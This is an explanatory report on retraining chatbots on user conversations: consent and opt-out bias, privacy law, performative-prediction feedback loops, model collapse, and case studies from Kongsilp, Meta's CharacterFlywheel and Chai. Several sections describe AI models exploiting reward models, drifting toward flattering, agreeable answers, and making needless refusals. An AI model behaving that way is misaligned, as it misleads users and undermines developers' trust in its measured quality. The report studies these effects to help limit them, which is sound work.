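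Medical research offers the best measurements of how people who consent differ from those who refuse, because hospitals often hold some information about patients who refuse. *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records* (Kho et al., 2009) reviewed 17 studies with about 162,000 eligible patients, two-thirds of whom consented. Those who took part often differed from those who didn't in age, sex, income or health, but not in a consistent direction. A company therefore can't adjust for opt-outs by assuming, without checking, that the people who opt out are, for example, younger or more expert.

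Jack Tu and colleagues (2004) found a very large gap in a Canadian stroke registry that needed each patient's consent. In hospital, 6.9 percent of enrolled patients died, compared with 21.7 percent of those not enrolled. About half the patients or more were missing, so the formula gives an error of at least 7 points, and strokes looked much less deadly in the registry than they were. Many of the sickest patients were missing because staff could not get an answer from them in time, so the case is better evidence about opt-in, where silence counts as no, than about people who actively refuse.

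In one study included in a 2023 review of consent to the reuse of health records, by Yvonne de Man and colleagues, 21 percent of patients consented under opt-in, and 95.6 percent remained under opt-out. De Man and colleagues also concluded that opt-in produced less representative groups. If the included and missing patients differed by 20 points on some measure in both cases, the error would be about 16 points under opt-in and 1 point under opt-out. The difference might not be the same in both cases, though, because most of the people missing under opt-in did nothing, while those missing under opt-out objected.

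### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. One is consent, which would make training opt-in. Companies that train on conversations by default usually rely on legitimate interest instead, which does not require users' agreement but gives them a right to object. For Gemini, Google relies on legitimate interest to improve its models with users' written chats, but asks for consent to use their audio and live recordings. By default, it therefore trains on written chats but not on audio or live recordings.

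In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how to judge such claims. The company has to identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and show that people's interests do not outweigh it. That last step depends partly on what users could reasonably expect. The board accepted that AI development can pass this test, and suggested safeguards such as letting people object, without giving a reason, before training begins. It also warned that unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful, unless the model is truly anonymous.

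The GDPR bans most processing of data about health, religion or sexuality unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but legitimate interest is not. A user can mention a diagnosis in any chat, and a company can't reliably find every mention. If regulators read the ban strictly, default training on chats would be hard to defend in Europe even with a good opt-out.

So far, European regulators have mostly pushed companies to offer better opt-outs. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service a month later after making changes that included adding a form for objecting to training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training without an adequate legal basis, and OpenAI appealed.

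Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta then announced it would start on May 27, 2025, using public posts and conversations with its chatbot but not private WhatsApp messages. Users could object, and PPC Land (2025) quotes Meta's policy as relying on legitimate interests. A German consumer organization asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, and the court refused in May 2025. The ruling was preliminary and mainly concerned public posts, so it doesn't settle how the law applies to private chats with an AI.

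The United States has no general federal privacy law. King and colleagues list six rights under California's privacy law, the strongest state law. These include rights to delete data, refuse its sale and limit some uses of sensitive data, but no general right to keep one's chats out of a company's own training. Privacy laws in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island also took effect in 2026. In January, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* added a separate health-data policy for people who connect health apps to Claude and are in states with consumer health privacy laws.

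California's Training Data Transparency Act, which also took effect in 2026, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. King and colleagues expected it to have little effect because the summaries can be so general. Meta's summary supports their expectation, since it lists interactions with AI features as a source and gives the total amount of data as "trillions of tokens", with no indication of how many came from chats.

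### Whether opt-in would narrow the data

One privacy argument for opt-in is that few people know what they have agreed to. King and colleagues point out that users rarely read privacy policies, and that disclosing something in a chat can reveal more than disclosing it elsewhere, since someone asking about an illness may also explain how they got it. Children can't legally consent. According to a passage in Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) that was updated in 2025, the company may also train on messages that people share with its AI features. A user can therefore hand over a friend's message, and the friend has no say under either opt-in or opt-out. Opt-in would at least limit this to users who had agreed to share their chats.

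The main argument against opt-in is that only unusual people would bother to do it. Suppose 10 percent of users object to training, 70 percent don't care and 20 percent are keen to help. Suppose also that long, detailed answers appeal to 40 percent of the objectors, 60 percent of the indifferent users and 80 percent of the keen ones. The true average is 62 percent. Under opt-out, only the objectors leave, and the company measures 64.4 percent. Under opt-in, only the keen users contribute data, and it measures 80 percent. If the company makes everyone choose and the indifferent users split evenly, it measures 67.3 percent.

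But the result depends on the keen users being different from the indifferent ones. If 60 percent of the keen users also like long answers, the true average is 58 percent and the company sees 60 percent under all three rules. Opt-in would then reduce the amount of data without making it any less representative. Companies could investigate which case is closer to the truth without training on refused chats. For instance, they could invite a random sample of users to a paid study with separate consent and compare those who had opted out with the rest.

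The smaller volume of data is a weaker objection to opt-in. If one in five of a billion users agreed, the company would still have conversations from 200 million people, more than human reviewers could ever read. Anthropic also built competitive models while it trained on consumers' chats only with their explicit permission. A small company, or a product with few users in a given language, could spare much less data.

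## What makes retraining a feedback loop

Opt-outs and selection effects determine which conversations a company has at a given moment. Once the company trains a model on those conversations and releases it, people talk to the new model, and their next conversations differ partly because of the training.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this situation its standard mathematical form. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D, but in the performative setting they come from D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with weights θ.

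The usual response is to retrain. Each new model is the one with the lowest average error, or loss ℓ, on the data its predecessor produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ).

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower error, with each model measured on the data it would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 60 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.3 points. The stable forecast is 64.3 percent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 75 percent, although the coin then lands heads only 67.5 percent of the time. That forecast is wrong,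 but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230) because it makes the coin more predictable.

A chatbot can be stable or have a low error without being good for its users. It may be stable because people have grown used to it, and its error may be low partly because it has made people easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

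ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data can move when the weights move by one unit, β is how sharply the gradient of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data determine the best model. The condition requires the data to respond weakly to the model compared with how firmly they determine it. Each retraining then changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the one before. Without the condition, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, the retrained model's forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

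The loss of a large language model doesn't have the bowl shape that the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a company's chatbot will settle. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) cites work by Kabra and Patel in which retraining, even in simpler settings, settled far from the optimal model or not at all. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a company would have to measure how much its data change when the model does.

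### A toy model of agreeable answers

Suppose a share x of a chatbot's answers side with the user whether or not the user is right, and that after each retraining the share becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 0.10 + k · xₜ.

The 0.10 is the share that training would produce without influence from the current model. k is how much of the present share carries over, for instance because users rate agreement more highly once they are used to it. The share settles at 0.10/(1 − k), up to a maximum of 1.

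| Retrainings | Agreeable answers, k = 0.5 | Agreeable answers, k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 19% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| 20 | 20.0% | 89.1% |
| In the long run | 20% | 100% |

In this rule, k corresponds to εβ/γ. Both values of k are below 1, so both loops converge. Convergence means only that the share stops changing, which can happen even at 100 percent. After one retraining, the two loops' shares are still close, at 15 and 19 percent, and an A/B test of a single update could easily miss the difference.

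*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies the same kind of rule for entire prediction functions. A company can estimate k after two retrainings by dividing the second change by the first. In the right-hand column, this gives (27.1 − 19)/(19 − 10) = 0.9. The company could in principle detect a strong loop this early, but the method assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime, and a live product's users and features change all the time.

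Hardt concludes that, with suitable limits on the size of the predictions, repeated retraining will end up ranking items by quality even if a click depends 90 percent on how prominently a platform displays an item and only 10 percent on the item's quality. This happens because quality is the "stable signal", the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence.

This is less reassuring for chatbots, because the stable signal is whatever users reward before the model has influenced them, and that may include being agreed with. The ranking can also change if some answers feed back more strongly than others, which Hardt's formulas allow. Suppose accurate answers start with an appeal of 0.12 and a k of 0.2, while agreeable answers start with an appeal of 0.10 and a k of 0.6. The appeal of accurate answers settles at 0.15 and that of agreeable answers at 0.25, so agreeable answers overtake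 accurate ones.

Recommender systems are an older example of such a loop. A video platform promotes the videos it predicts people will watch, people watch what they are shown, and the watch times seem to confirm the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes feedback loops as common in product recommendation and less common in weather forecasting. In its example of a self-defeating prediction, a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted and arranges follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. Chatbots can also have self-correcting loops. If users complain about broken code and training on the complaints fixes the code, the fault shrinks with each round. The toy model represents this with a negative k, and at k = −0.5 the share settles at 6.7 percent.

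### How a model changes its successor's data

A chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a recommender mostly selects items that other people made. The chatbot can therefore change the text that later models learn from, as well as what people ask, how they judge the answers and who keeps using it.

*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations of 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were less polite and more fragmentary. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the model to infer it. If people also become less polite in their replies, a company that treats thanks as approval will measure lower approval even though the answers are no worse.

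The comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their habits, since the people may differ. The Copilot users whom Hicke and Tomlinson followed barely changed theirs, with messages becoming only 6 to 10 percent more complex over time. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* found similarly persistent habits in WildChat. People who wrote "please" in their first five conversations did so in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. But when 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. They chose when to switch, so the new model may not have been the cause, but the result suggests that habits are most likely to change when a new model is released.

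**How people judge.** *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes move slightly toward what the model currently produces. The paper proves that if a company trains only on outputs that users picked, a kind of output with a large enough head start becomes the only kind the model produces, and users' tastes settle on it. In an experiment with an image generator and simulated users who liked airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the simulated users liked cats, the generator shifted to cats instead.

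The experiment is weaker evidence for the role of changing tastes than the proof might suggest. The simulated users liked airplanes from the start, and their tastes moved only 1 percent of the way toward the model's output each round. Repeatedly selecting for a fixed taste would have had much the same effect, and the lock-in persisted when Wei and colleagues varied how fast tastes changed. As evidence about real people, they cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions.

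Suppose 60 percent of users like agreeable answers and 40 percent dislike them. The company tunes its model to the majority, and a quarter of the remaining dissatisfied users leave after each update. After five updates, 86 percent of the remaining users like agreeable answers. Nobody has changed their mind, but preference for agreeable answers would appear to be growing in the logs. After each update, the company would seem to have more reason to make the model even more agreeable.

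*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* gives some evidence that, from the beginning, users who stay differ from users who leave. The more people varied their phrasing in their first few conversations, the longer they kept using the chatbot. This correlation doesn't show that a particular model drove anyone away.

People publish text that chatbots wrote, and developers collect it from the internet as training data. Chatbot replies can therefore end up in training data even when users have opted out of training on their conversations, and one company's model can learn from another's. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining on data that include earlier models' outputs can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases, and that the amplification depends largely on how the model chooses its outputs. Suppose 60 percent of human replies to a boast are flattering. A model that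 always gives the most likely kind of reply will flatter every time. If it writes half of the replies in the next training set and people write the rest, 80 percent will be flattering. If the model instead varies its replies in the same proportions as people do, the share stays at 60 percent.

In experiments with images and text, outputs that resembled this kind of sampling were often more stable. RLHF tends to remove this protection because it concentrates a model's answers on those that score well. People also filter the outputs. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that machine-written text persists only if people or institutions choose to keep it.

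### Over-optimization and model collapse

Over-optimization can also make a model worse over time without any change in its users. It occurs when a policy learns to produce answers that a reward model scores too highly, and it can happen within a single training run on an old log of conversations. If a company stopped collecting conversations, any feedback loop through users would stop, but over-optimization would continue as long as the company kept training against the same reward model.

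The distinction is less sharp when the company regularly retrains the reward model on the current policy's answers. Retraining should correct the reward model's mistakes, because the answers that exploit them now get rated. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that it can also entrench them. The policy determines which answers the reward model learns from, but standard training ignores this effect on future rewards. In a simulation with a fixed measure of true quality, the policy first approached the best answer and then drifted away. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent quality accurately.

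Gauthier and colleagues then added a correction for the policy's effect on the reward model and tested it on Llama 3.2 1B. Excluding ties, the corrected model's answers beat those from standard training in 63 percent of comparisons when the correction used the true preferences, and in 55 percent when it had to estimate them. A second AI model supplied these "true" preferences and a third judged the results, so the test provides little evidence about people. It qualifies Cursor's argument that live users turn every trick into a bug report, because the reports help only if the reward model can learn from them.

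The other process is model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the decline of generative models as developers train each generation on more text or images from earlier ones. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 texts, and each new model is trained only on 1,000 texts from its predecessor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of those texts contains the phrase, and a model trained without it is unlikely to produce it.

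How serious model collapse is depends on the assumptions and on how collapse is defined. *Position* (2025) found at least eight definitions. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), theory predicts collapse when synthetic data replace all earlier data, but adding synthetic data to the existing data can keep training stable. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports the criticism that many catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training setups.

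Hardt's equations show why a small share of human text can greatly reduce a model's errors. If 10 percent of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth per round, leaving 12 percent of it after 20 rounds. Keeping all the old data as well guards against collapse, but it also preserves old errors and makes the correction much slower. Halving the gap then takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds.

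Interaction logs bring in new human writing every day, so ordinary model collapse is less of a worry. But the theorems that support this assume that the human text doesn't depend on the model, and messages written in reply to a chatbot do.

### Small models retrained every night

Kongsilp ran the longest controlled test of such a loop, putting small models through 127 "lives" of up to a year. Each day a model with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good, and the model trained on those overnight. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. The model's score, from 0 to 100, is its average match on 50 test requests that it never trained on. The table gives averages, mostly over five runs.

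| Who judged the attempts | Score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model itself | 27.0 | |
| The model itself, shown the user's reaction | 23.1 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 | |
| A separate reader, version 1 | 39.7 | |
| A separate reader, version 2 | 22.5 | |
| A separate reader, version 3 | 45.1 | 14.7 after 60 days |
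| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 | |

When the model was trained on true outcomes, its score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. The model had learned to complete purchases. At first it bought something in only 19 percent of the tests, because it usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training it bought something in 99 percent, but the products matched the requests no better than before.

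Models that judged themselves improved almost as fast and then declined. On day 7 they averaged 55, or 45 if they also saw the user's reaction, and every model's score had fallen by day 14. In the year-long runs, the average peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and never recovered. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the small set of added weights that stored each night's learning, and the score declined with all of them.

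Such a decline could reinforce itself, even with simulated users who never change. When the model gets worse, failures make up a larger share of the data that a judge with the same error rates lets into training. This follows from Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example about thanks.

Kongsilp next tried a separate judge, a small model that nightly training did not change. It was given the request and the user's reaction, but not the attempt. The first version worked for two weeks with users who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the simulated users more realistic, so that some of them gave up politely. One asked for loafers, got nothing, and wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The second version of the judge gave this message the top score. Three of the five runs with that version learned from such messages on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and never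 recovered.

The third version first checked whether a message was a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0 percent of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8 percent for the second version, but it identified fewer plain acceptances (59 percent compared with 70 percent). It had an advantage on this test because Kongsilp had built it after seeing the second version fail, and its instructions included an example very close to the loafers message.

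Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from one polite give-up. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10 percent of what they learned came from failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the runs judged by true outcomes. Having so few lessons may explain the drop, but runs with the first reader had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this explanation by limiting a true-outcome run to two lessons a day.

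The other benchmark, τ²-bench, is the customer-service simulation mentioned earlier, and it covers an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Its customers can't see the outcome and often thank an agent that has failed. The third reader understood the thanks correctly, and 80 percent of the conversations it selected for training were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23 to 4 percent.

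The model trained on true outcomes also declined, with its overall success rate falling from 23 to 13 percent. Nearly three-quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, where it improved from 28 to 35 percent. On telecom tasks, which it never practiced, it fell from 32 to 10 percent. A model that learns only from its successes may specialize in what it already does well, but this evidence is only suggestive because the tests were small and each condition had three runs.

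Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to finish with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This weakens to −0.61 without the true-outcome runs. Kongsilp notes that the correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test, since all the models started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven finished with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 finished at 28 or above, and the model in the remaining run never learned from anything.

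These models were tiny and their users were simulated, and real users may be more or less polite. The comparison with true outcomes is also imperfect, because the runs with the other judges included second attempts and training on preference pairs. A product with millions of conversations won't collapse because of one misread message, as a model with a handful of lessons can. But more conversations don't help if the company's software regularly mistakes politeness for success.

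### What damps a loop and what amplifies it

A company can weaken a loop by limiting how far each retraining follows the new data. In Hardt's equations, a penalty of strength δ divides the right-hand side of the toy model by 1 + δ. With k = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, agreeable answers settle at 33 percent instead of 100. The penalty also shrinks the 0.10, so it reduces the influence of what users really want as well as that of the old model. The KL penalty in RLHF can have a similar effect if developers always measure it from the same starting policy. Gauthier and colleagues note that in practice developers may measure it from the previous round's policy, and then many small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

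Data that the model didn't influence also help. When Wei and colleagues drew 90 percent of each round's training images from a fixed, balanced collection, the ten categories stayed close to equal whatever users liked at the start. A smaller amount can be enough if a company chooses it well. When one-third of the data came from a collection weighted toward four categories the researchers wanted to protect, all four stayed above the 8 percent target, but none did when half the data came from a balanced collection. These results rest on experiments more than on theory, because at the settings Wei and colleagues used, their proof guarantees a single outcome only if user-picked outputs make up less than about one part in ten billion of the data.

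Strong selection makes a loop faster. In the same model, the more candidates users choose from, the sooner the favorite replaces all the others. A loop also gets stronger when the model judges its own work, when dissatisfied users leave, and when the company trains only on answers that users approved. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proves that the more a model changes the data it learns from, the harder it is to generalize from them.

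Frequent retraining can speed up a feedback loop or help limit it. At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, a loop with k = 0.9 per round would raise the share of agreeable answers from 10 to 69 percent in ten rounds, or about two days. However, smaller updates may carry over less each time, and a fast cycle lets a company reverse a bad change sooner. To notice the change, the company has to track a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as whether the code passes its tests.

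## A retraining cycle in a live product: Meta's character chatbots

Meta has run a retraining loop on a product with millions of users. Its AI Studio lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 versions of the language model behind these characters between early 2024 and spring 2025. Meta tested the first seven mostly in-house. After the public launch on July 29, 2024, it released a new version every three to six weeks, each trained partly on users' conversations with earlier versions.

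The project's goal was to increase engagement, meaning how much people used the characters. It is therefore good evidence on whether a loop can increase use, but much weaker evidence on whether the loop is good for users.

### From conversations to a new version

Each cycle began with recent conversations. Software first removed those that broke safety rules or contained identifying details, and Nie and colleagues write that nothing identifying a person reached annotators or training. But four contractors who reviewed chats with Meta's AI told Business Insider that they saw unredacted personal data more often in Meta's projects than in those of other companies (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Meta replied that it limits what contractors see but allows access to some personal information in projects on personalization. The article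 is about Meta's chatbots in general, so it doesn't show that this project's filter failed.

The software then dropped prompts that were nearly identical in meaning and adjusted the mix of the rest. No character could supply more than 3 percent of the conversations, and at least 10 percent of the samples had to be opening exchanges. Meta also balanced languages, regions and purposes. The cap applies to characters rather than users, so someone who talks to dozens of characters could still have a large influence.

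Next, trained annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Some judged logged conversations, and others chatted with a character themselves. Meta discarded pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor long or emoji-filled replies.

Meta trained the main reward model on the annotators' rankings, and trained smaller models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or another message within ten minutes. It then used rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies to a user's prompt and the best one becomes a training example if it scores above a threshold. The deployed model had 70 billion weights, but some of the replies it learned from came from a stronger model with 405 billion.

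Training started with supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 on these and other examples. A small round of DPO then fixed urgent safety and style problems. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote only the next reply to a fixed conversation history, so the reward never depended on how a whole conversation turned out.

Meta compared the candidates with the current version on public benchmarks, on reward-model scores for conversations kept out of training, and on automatic counts of faults such as refusals. A candidate that passed these checks and a safety review went into a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10 percent of traffic going to it and 10 percent to the current version.

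### Breadth, depth and the results

Meta measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the share of days on which a person used the characters, averaged over everyone in the group, including people who never did. Depth is

(total engagement of the group) / (number of people who engaged at all),

where engagement could be, for example, the number of messages sent. The lift is the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeds the current version's.

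Depth is subject to survivorship bias. If half of the users send 100 messages each and half send 10, depth is 55. If a new version drives away half of the light users before they send anything, depth rises to 70, even though users send fewer messages in total. Breadth falls because it counts the people who left as zeros.

The table gives the results for the eight versions released after the launch. The win rates show how often a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's, on prompts from users and on prompts from Meta's internal testing.

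| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (November) | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
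| 14 (February) | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Seven of the eight versions raised depth. Nie and colleagues report that the same seven also raised breadth, but version 8's breadth fell slightly, by less than the margin of error. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had gains in both measures that were clearly larger than chance would explain. If every version's effect had lasted, the eight together would have raised breadth by about 21 percent and depth by about 74 percent. Overall engagement grew strongly, but Nie and colleagues caution that the model updates were not the only cause.

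Some of the lifts came from new features. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent in a test against a text-only version. That is version 9's entire lift. Version 10's characters could also send pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of engagement in that release.

A separate test gives better evidence that recent conversations helped. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from older versions' conversations. The first had 10.6 percent more depth and 1.6 percent more breadth. A prompt includes the character's earlier replies, so a model trained on old conversations learns to continue exchanges it would no longer get into. The recent prompts may also have helped because they matched users' current interests. For comparison, changing the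 reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by about as much (1.5 percent).

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had the best reward model scores yet on user traffic, with a win rate of 70.7 percent. But its win rate on internal traffic dropped to 43.7 percent, breadth hardly changed, and depth fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization, in which the reward model scored version 12's replies too highly.

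Meta responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65 percent, and ideally near 60. The results support this rule only weakly. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 percent on user traffic and the largest gain in breadth. Version 11, at 66.5 percent, had one of the two largest gains in depth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, although version 14's 68.1 percent exceeded it.

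A large gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for every other version. But one failure is not enough to test either rule.

### Why Meta did not optimize users' reactions directly

The models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs up or send further messages mostly ranked versions the same way as the main reward model. Meta still decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning because it had found four biases that a policy could exploit.

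One problem is that feedback can be delayed. Users often don't react to a clarifying question but give a thumbs up to the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on these ratings learns to write long answers instead of asking questions. Cursor's coding agent had the opposite problem because its reward let it safely avoid risky edits by asking questions.

Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when characters often say things like "thank you" and "have a good night". As a result, the reward model gives higher scores to flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this problem with OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT.

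The share of positive reactions also depends on the activity. Suppose 90 percent of reactions are positive in romantic role-play and 60 percent in image generation. A reward model could then predict reactions fairly well just by detecting romantic role-play. A policy trained on the reward model's scores could raise them by turning other conversations romantic.

Finally, the predictions depended too heavily on the user's earlier mood. If a user is already delighted, any next reply gets a high score, so the score is little help in picking the best reply.

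Meta therefore used predictions of thumbs up and further messages only as extra scores when picking examples to imitate. Engagement still guided the project, because annotators ranked replies by it and Meta measured it in A/B tests.

An earlier experiment suggests what Meta avoided. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies from the public BlenderBot site to train programs that predict users' reactions. The chatbot wrote 20 candidate replies, and one of these programs picked one. When it picked the reply that users were most likely to answer, the share of controversial replies rose from 17 to 24.5 percent and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 percent, and crowdworkers liked the replies no better than the original model's. When it picked the reply most likely to get a joyful answer of at least five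 words, controversial replies fell to 8.5 percent and crowdworkers preferred the result. User reactions can therefore be useful, but the effect on a chatbot depends heavily on which reactions a company rewards.

### Old reward models on new data

Meta collected annotators' preferences in batches and trained a new reward model after each batch. The table shows how often the September 2024 reward model picked the reply that annotators preferred. Guessing would pick it 50 percent of the time.

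| Batch | Logged conversations | Annotators' own chats |
|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| October | 57.2% | 50.3% |
| November | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| December | 57.5% | 51.3% |

If each release changes the conversations that follow, a reward model should go out of date in this way. Such a change would also help explain version 12, because a reward model learns from earlier versions' replies and then scores a new version's replies.

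But accuracy fell at the first new batch and then stayed level, whereas steady drift would have lowered it further each month. This suggests that each batch had its own peculiarities, perhaps because different annotators worked on it or different models wrote the replies. Meta also changed some of the questions it asked annotators, although it tried to keep the guidelines consistent.

Disagreement among annotators also contributes to the drop. In another test, training raised a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0 to 60.2 percent when a single annotator's choice counted as correct, but from 66.8 to 71.0 percent on pairs where all three annotators agreed. But noisy labels can't explain the whole drop, because the December reward model scored 74.2 percent on December's logged conversations.

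Meta could narrow down the cause by having annotators judge September's pairs again in December. If their choices had changed, their standards would have changed too. If not, the conversations would be the more likely cause. Neither result would show whether users' tastes had changed, since these labels came from annotators.

### Whether the cycle corrects itself

Nie and colleagues argue that closely monitored retraining is self-correcting, because new faults disappeared within a few versions. Their best example is the rate of needless refusals. On internal prompts, it rose from 17 percent in version 4 to 29 percent in version 5, then fell to 14.6 percent by version 15. On user prompts, it fell from 48.8 percent in version 9 to 14.9 percent in version 14, then rose to 20.4 percent in version 15.

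The evidence on tone is less complete. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47 percent to 63 percent by version 8, and the share without a preachy tone rose from 76 percent in version 4 to 95 percent in version 11. Nie and colleagues report no figures by version after that. A more positive tone may not be an improvement, since the characters could have become more flattering rather than kinder.

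Nie and colleagues also describe a jump in emoji use in versions 11 and 12 that Meta then corrected, but their figures by version don't support this. The share of replies with emojis was 27.8 percent in version 1, 20.2 percent in version 10, and about 16 percent in versions 11 and 12. They give no figures for later versions.

Characters became better at staying in role. They broke their instructions in 26.6 percent of test replies in version 2 and 5.8 percent in version 8. Most of this improvement came before the public launch, so it is stronger evidence that Meta's annotation worked than that learning from users did.

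An experiment on emojis shows how a model's habit can reinforce itself. Meta hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them directly, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns, many of which a previous version wrote. The reward model may also have given higher scores to a chatty tone that tends to come with emojis.

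In most of these cases, people made the corrections. When characters answered Hindi speakers in English, for example, Meta collected new examples and preference pairs, and the failure rate on a difficult test fell from 75 to 1.5 percent. A fault that the team didn't target could keep growing. The score on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, fell from 70.0 percent in version 8 to 55.8 percent in version 14. Measuring this decline didn't reverse it, though weaker coding may not matter much for a role-playing character.

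The main measures that Nie and colleagues list don't include users' well-being, their dependence on the characters, or how often the characters agree with false or harmful statements, and the retraining cycle can't correct problems in these areas if nobody tracks them.

### Chai's experiments and effects beyond a week

Three years earlier, the companion app Chai had tested engagement over a longer period. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the app's logs. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking, didn't press the button for a different reply, or gave it enough stars. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. In the best case, conversations became 70 percent longer.

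Chai did not retrain the chatbot itself. Irvine and colleagues left that for future work, under the name "data fly-wheel". They did follow new users for 30 days, with these results relative to a chatbot without a reward model:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
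| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

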